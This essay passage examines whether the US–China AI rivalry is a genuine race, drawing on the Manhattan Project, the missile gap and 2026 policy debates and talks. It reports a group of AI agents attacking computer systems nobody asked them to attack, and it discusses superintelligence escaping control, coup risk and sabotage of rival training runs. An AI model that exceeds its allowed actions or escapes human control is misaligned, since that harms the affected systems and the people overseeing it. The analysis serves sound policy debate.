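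In his October 2, 2026 column for the Financial Times, Tooze describes the Manhattan Project as a model of government industrial policy and the beginning of large-scale public funding for university science. Private companies, by contrast, developed AI from the technology behind search engines and online advertising. They first paid for it from their own profits and later turned to Wall Street as costs rose. The people in charge are therefore business owners with large conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn about the dangers of AI and ask for regulation, many people suspect that they want to keep competitors out.

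Private origins alone do not rule out a later government takeover of AI. Nuclear physics also began outside the government, in university laboratories that partly relied on private foundations, and the Army took control within four years of the discovery of fission. But unlike the physicists of 1939, AI companies have shareholders, and a government that took over the companies would have to compensate them unless it persuaded the courts that it did not need to.

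Tooze is also right that AI may be harder to stop than the Manhattan Project was. He repeats a colleague's remark that ending the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Today's AI, in his words, runs on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". There is some evidence for his concern about markets, since doubt about future demand for chips caused Nvidia's record stock market loss in January 2025.

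The damage to the wider economy could be smaller than the damage to share prices. Econbrowser points out that much of the AI spending goes to imported goods, so it adds less to American GDP than the totals suggest. A halt would still hurt construction companies, power suppliers and data center lenders. Some generals and scientists would have objected in secret if Roosevelt had canceled the Manhattan Project in 1944, whereas a president who tried to stop AI development in 2026 would have faced public opposition from millions of investors.

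## Whether there was a race, and whether winning it would help

The Sputnik and Manhattan Project comparisons both rest on a race premise, the assumption that two countries are competing for the same AI goal and that reaching it first brings a decisive prize. The premise combines three claims:

- The rival is trying to build the same thing.
- The country that builds it first gains a decisive advantage.
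- The winner keeps control of what it builds.

An argument for racing depends on three assumptions. China must want the same thing, or an American crash program has no one to beat. The advantage from winning must be large and lasting, or the United States could tolerate coming second. And someone must be able to control the result, or it matters little who built it.

Americans in 1942 and 1958 had to guess their rivals' goals, but historians can now check those guesses against what Germany and the Soviet Union were doing.

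### The German bomb program

The German army began funding uranium research in 1939, within months of the discovery of fission in Berlin. Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, and the uranium mines of occupied Czechoslovakia. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling Czech uranium. Many refugee physicists knew the German scientists personally and assumed that Germany was ahead.

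By 1942 a German bomb was no longer a real danger. The German army had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it handed the research to a civilian council. That June, Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take years, and he asked for so little money that Speer lost interest. The work continued as a small reactor project, which by common estimates cost about a thousandth as much as the Manhattan Project.

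The Allies did not know this. In late 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, set up a unit called Alsos to follow the advancing armies and find out what German scientists had done. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, went through a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. The following April, the unit found the last German reactor in a rock cellar in the village of Haigerloch. It had never sustained a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago had done in December 1942.

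The United States had therefore spent most of the project racing a country that had given up on building a bomb. The fear was reasonable in 1939, and even in 1942, because Germany had the scientists and the uranium, and underestimating it could have lost the war. But the project did not slow down after Strasbourg, which suggests that a program started because of a rival can acquire other reasons to continue. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that Germany had given up, and almost no one followed him.

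### The missile gap

In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. In September 1961, after the first spy satellites had photographed much of the country, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Probably about four were ready to fire. The United States had several dozen by then.

The analysts had estimated what Soviet factories could build if the government gave missiles full priority, but they had little evidence that it had done so. Khrushchev encouraged the overestimate by boasting that his country was producing missiles like sausages. U-2 spy planes had covered only part of Soviet territory, so no one could prove that the missiles they hadn't found were not in the rest of it.

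John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and his defense secretary told reporters a few weeks after the inauguration that there wasn't one. The United States still deployed more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1967, and the Soviet Union passed that number around 1970. Soviet leaders had several reasons for their buildup, including their retreat over Cuba in 1962, but the American response to a Soviet lead that didn't exist probably helped start an arms race.

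In both cases, Americans mistakenly inferred what a rival was doing from what it was able to do. Anyone who argues that China is racing toward AGI because it has good engineers and wants to lead the world in AI is making a similar inference.

### China's aims in 2025 and 2026

The Commission offered no public evidence in 2024 that China was racing to build AGI. Two years later, the evidence was still mixed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that, at least in public, China was not obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to reach superintelligence before the United States. They do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. Leading Chinese companies were publishing their models' weights, which would be strange in a race for a decisive weapon.

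Chinese government policy also emphasizes using AI more than inventing a superior form of it. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no date for AGI. The Commission's own staff described Chinese policy in the same way in March 2026.

Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said for years that the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence his company's ultimate goal.

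In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes chips run AI models quickly. Liu expected AI to match his own skill within a year. He kept working anyway, reasoning that other companies would build such models even if he stopped and that he had no choice but to "join the cruel arms race". He also wrote that he did not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to share the most advanced AI with everyone.

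Liu is one engineer, and he was describing competition among companies rather than a plan of the Chinese state. But his post is good evidence that some people in Chinese laboratories feel they are in a race and are motivated partly by the prospect of permanent American leadership.

Chinese companies were competing to build AGI, but there was no public sign of a government crash program to do so. Officials who say that "China is racing" do not distinguish between the companies and the government. That difference could disappear quickly, since a government can take over private research. The lack of public evidence is also not conclusive, since an outside observer in 1943 would have found little sign of the Manhattan Project. An equivalent program would be harder to hide today, because China is short of advanced chips and would have to gather a large share of them in a few very large data centers.

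The United States did not consistently act as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the winner would dominate the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that could help it win.

### Technology companies and the race narrative

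*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines who promoted the idea of a race. It treats technology companies and their leaders as power brokers between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues, who draw on the paper, write that much of the lobbying behind the race narrative comes from the technology industry. They also cite it for the claim that the narrative increases secrecy about AI development and reduces cooperation on safety research. In a book chapter, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that American actors created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to build superintelligence to gain lasting dominance.

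There is plenty of evidence that companies have used the race to argue for policies they want. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not. That November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that China was going to win, and mentioned its lighter regulation and cheaper energy. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for measures to speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals.

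Nvidia, which earns money from customers in China, has opposed export controls, while Anthropic wants to keep them. Both describe their position as the way to stay ahead. People have therefore used the race premise, like the Sputnik comparison, to support opposite policies on chips.

A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but does not make it false. Rendall and colleagues accept that some of the people who describe a race sincerely believe in it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion about American actors is a little too strong, because Alibaba's chief executive named superintelligence as a goal and Chinese state media claimed the lead after R1. It is more accurate when applied to the Chinese government, since most of the claims that the government is racing have come from Americans, who have offered little proof.

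### The argument of "The Manhattan Trap"

A supporter of racing could reply that China's present aims matter little, because superintelligence would be so powerful that any government would want it once it came within reach. Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, published a month after the Commission asked for its AGI program. They examine what else follows from the assumptions that would justify a race, without trying to prove that superintelligence is possible or would be decisive.

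One assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The gain would have to come suddenly, since other countries could otherwise keep up or intervene. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy American cities is not at America's mercy. The other assumption is that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. A government that did not understand this would have no reason to race.

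Katzke and Futerman leave ordinary AGI out of their main argument because a country might benefit from it mostly by using it throughout the economy. The Commission asked for AGI, but the stricter half of its definition describes something close to superintelligence, so Katzke and Futerman's argument applies to that half.

**War.** If the United States were about to win the race, China's nuclear weapons would soon stop protecting it. A Chinese government that puts survival first might then attack American data centers and chip factories while it still could, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. It could also try to steal the model. If the theft succeeded, the American lead would disappear, but if American security prevented it, China would have more reason to attack.

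Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. China might not realize what is happening, but then the United States has no one to race against. The United States might hide the project, but its energy use, supply chains and staff would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win the race itself, in which case the race would be too close for either side to make time for safety.

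An AI system that could overpower the Chinese military could also overpower the American one, so if AI could provide a decisive advantage, losing control of it would be as harmful as possible. Losing control would also be more likely, because the advantage depends on a sudden jump in ability, which leaves little time to find out whether control methods developed for weaker systems still work.

**Damage to democracy.** The small group in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans as the United States had over China, which would make a coup much easier. That group could be a company's managers, a project director or part of the security establishment. A fast, secret project would also give Congress and voters little chance to set limits beforehand.

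The danger of war is the most speculative of these, because Chinese leaders would have to trust a forecast enough to attack a nuclear power. The argument about control is stronger, since it follows almost directly from what "decisive" means. A supporter of racing can avoid this argument by saying that the advantage would be gradual, but then coming second would do less harm and there would be less reason to hurry.

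The argument does not apply to someone who only wants American companies to stay ahead in commercial AI or military software. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

A race could be dangerous and still unavoidable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off than if neither had. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

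The table shows the payoffs to the United States, and higher numbers are better. China's payoffs mirror these. The trust dilemma uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers, and changing one of them from 2 to 12 turns it into a prisoner's dilemma.

| | US holds back | US races (trust dilemma) | US races (prisoner's dilemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China holds back | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| China races | 0 | 1 | 1 |

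(Katzke and Futerman's printed table gives the 2 to the country that holds back alone, which contradicts their text. Here it goes to the country that races alone.)

In both games, if China races, the United States does better by racing too, scoring 1 instead of 0. The games differ if China holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States then scores 12 by racing and 10 by holding back, so it races. China reasons the same way, and each country ends up with 1. In the trust dilemma, a country that races alone scores only 2, because it may still start a war, lose control of its system or lose its democracy. Both countries can then settle on restraint, as long as each trusts the other enough.

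The numbers also determine how much trust is enough. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the United States does better by holding back when:

10*p* > 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*)

This simplifies to *p* > 1/9, or about 11%, which is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

But the answer depends heavily on how bad it is to hold back alone. A government that thought Chinese domination was far worse than a two-way race might replace the 0 with −20, and *p* would then have to exceed 72%. Katzke and Futerman's example of a realist government sets a still higher bar. That government thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. Because it cares only about survival, it chooses the 10% risk of building over the 20% risk of holding back. An agreement would change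 its decision only if it cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

Whether the situation is a trust dilemma therefore depends on how dangerous leaders think winning would be. Leaders who think they can control the system will need much more reassurance about China than leaders who doubt it. Research on whether control is possible could help cooperation as much as monitoring by satellites and inspectors.

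### Checking that a rival has stopped

Katzke and Futerman take their account of inspection from arms control research. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that arms control agreements are rare mainly because inspections that prove compliance can also expose military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added that agreements work best when a technology is not used throughout the economy and its military form is easy to tell apart from its civilian one.

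AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centers that satellites can see, and because the economy would not yet depend on it. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and chips that report how they are used could provide further evidence.

This argument was more convincing in 2024 than in late 2026. By then American companies were building huge data centers to serve ordinary customers, and one used to attempt superintelligence might look from above like one used to train any other company's next model. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. An agreement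 that relied on counting data centers would then be temporary, though it could still provide some years for safety research.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would restrain each other without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, others would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might secretly corrupt a training run, or bomb a data center if that failed. They argue that rivals would have reason to act whether or not the project's leaders could control a superintelligence, since losing control of it would endanger everyone and keeping control would threaten the rivals' independence.

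Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this position, and that it could be stable if governments handled it carefully. They recommend that each side make clear in advance how it would respond to which steps, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see enough of them to prevent a mistaken attack.

The original race for the bomb included sabotage of this kind. In February 1943, British-trained Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at a plant that supplied heavy water to Germany's reactor project. But Britain and Germany were already at war, and Germany had given up on building a bomb in time. The raid shows how willing a frightened government is to attack a rival's program and how easily it can misjudge that program's purpose.

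Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. This counts against their prediction, because the United States held back even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and an attack on American data centers today would be much more dangerous for the attacker.

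Rendall and colleagues share some of these doubts. They think many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not stop a project, and that a government would hesitate to fight a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. They would be more worried if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced chips, could also already be under way for other reasons.

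Sabotage is also a less reliable deterrent than nuclear retaliation, because a country can retaliate after an attack has clearly happened but has to sabotage a project before it succeeds, at a moment that may be hard to recognize. Destroying a data center also does not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere. Still, even a modest chance of an attack is a drawback that the Commission did not mention. Its program would have increased that chance by writing the aim of "racing to and acquiring" AGI into a public law, which Chinese leaders would have read.

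### Losing, fighting and losing control

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, divide the risks of a race into three: the United States could lose, the race could cause a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. Supporters of a race in Washington usually assume that the United States would win, which makes the risk of losing easy to overlook. If American pressure persuaded China to start a crash program, the United States would have created the competitor it feared.

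Their account of war relies less on a deliberate attack than Katzke and Futerman's. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they can measure AI ability only with imprecise tests, so two governments could both expect to win a war. AI would also speed up decisions in a crisis, and a country that was falling behind might let machines control part of its nuclear force. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, known as the "dead hand", because it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders.

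The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could defeat every countermeasure that protects nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues answer that mistaken fears of a first strike could be enough to make a government fire quickly. The missile gap supports them, since Americans spent years reacting to weapons that did not exist.

On loss of control, Rendall and colleagues argue that a race takes time and money away from safety research and makes it harder for the two countries to work on it together. If several developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one decides how much risk everyone runs. An American win would not prevent this, because the least cautious developer could be American.

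One proposal is to share AI safety methods with rival countries. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. It did so because Americans could have died if a Soviet weapon were stolen or launched by accident. Similarly, no country would gain from a rival losing control of a superintelligence. But some methods that make a model obey instructions also make it more useful, including to an army, so governments would have to choose which ones to share.

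### The case for staying ahead

The arguments against racing give too little weight to deception. American intelligence sometimes overestimated its rivals, but it also underestimated them. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The first Soviet test came in August 1949. The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program, partly in apparently civilian laboratories. President Boris Yeltsin admitted this only in 1992. A Chinese promise not to build superintelligence would be worth little without inspections, and China would have good reason to say the same about an American promise.

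Another argument is that a lead gives a country time to make its AI systems safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals could "cash in" part of its lead by pausing to work on safety, whereas a country in a close race would risk falling behind if it paused.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), combined this argument with a call to slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was that, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a large group of AI agents had attacked computer systems that no one had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

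Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in the evaluators. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) also covers commitments from the leaders of OpenAI and other companies.

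Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Otherwise those projects would take the lead and run the safety risks that American companies were trying to avoid. If they succeeded anyway, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-controlled drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes this argument and criticizes it.

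This is a better case for staying ahead than the Commission made, because Amodei admits that the technology could escape its makers' control and says what he would do with the time. But his numbers are hard to reconcile. He thinks that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. If the best Chinese models are only months behind, the United States could not delay that long without losing its lead. He therefore needs either export controls strict enough to widen the lead first or an agreement with China, which matters more to his plan than his limit on the slowdown suggests.

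Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asks what Amodei means by a lead. A country might have the best model while its rival has more factories, robots and working drones, and an advantage on a test might vanish with the next release. This is a fair objection to claims about military domination, which depends on production as well as software. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of forgetting, when discussing China, that advanced AI might not obey anyone. That is less fair, since Amodei lists the safety risks of Chinese projects before he mentions China's military, but he does assume that American companies would handle those risks better.

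Bauschard adds that a large American lead might make China think its chance to act against Taiwan is running out, which could tempt it to act. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China waits while the United States pulls ahead, and if American leaders then choose to use their lead to work on safety. Trump's decision in May 2026 to postpone his order on testing new models is some evidence that leaders will protect their lead rather than give up part of it for safety.

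In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects a pause partly because democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China or Russia, but they question whether the United States would still be democratic after a small group had gained control of a superintelligence. Amodei's outside evaluators would help reduce this risk if they could report their findings to the public or Congress, a check that a secret government project would lack.

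In her 2025 essay *Racing Toward Clarity*, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues instead that developing AGI faster could make relations between rivals more stable. One reason is that AGI might be less subject to the emotions and errors that lead people to misjudge an enemy, a point for which Rendall and colleagues cite her among others. The title suggests another reason, that rivals may fear the worst when they are unsure what AI can do. Better information did calm the Cold War when satellites showed how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

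However, the satellites revealed a rival's weapons without making either side stronger, whereas finishing AGI would end some of the uncertainty by giving one side the power that the other feared. Faster development could also leave governments less time to learn how the technology behaves. Better tests and shared information about incidents would reduce uncertainty without a race. Kreps's argument is most persuasive if AGI turns out to be less powerful than people fear, because seeing it work would reassure everyone.

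### The American–Chinese talks of 2026

The two governments began to discuss these dangers directly while still competing. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the announcement did not specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the leaders agreed to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so the term in the dialogue's title does not mean that they were negotiating about systems far beyond human ability.

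At first, only the American side gave details. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements, though Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This went further than a 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side had explained how the new agreement would work. A person can be involved in a decision but have little control over it, for example when approving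 a computer's list of targets in a few seconds.

The leaders disagreed about going further. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi's position may be self-interested, because a country that is behind gains from a rule that slows the country ahead. Amodei welcomed the incident channel and wanted more cooperation, but also wanted to keep the export controls. Beijing could see that combination as an offer to cooperate on terms that would make the American lead permanent.

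Rivals have cooperated while still building weapons against each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the test ban that August. The 2026 talks are similar evidence that competition with China doesn't rule out every agreement. They are much weaker evidence that the two countries could agree not to build superintelligence, because neither promised to limit its models or let the other inspect anything. A harder test would be a rule on which AI incidents each government must report, because governments would have to admit failures that their rival could exploit.
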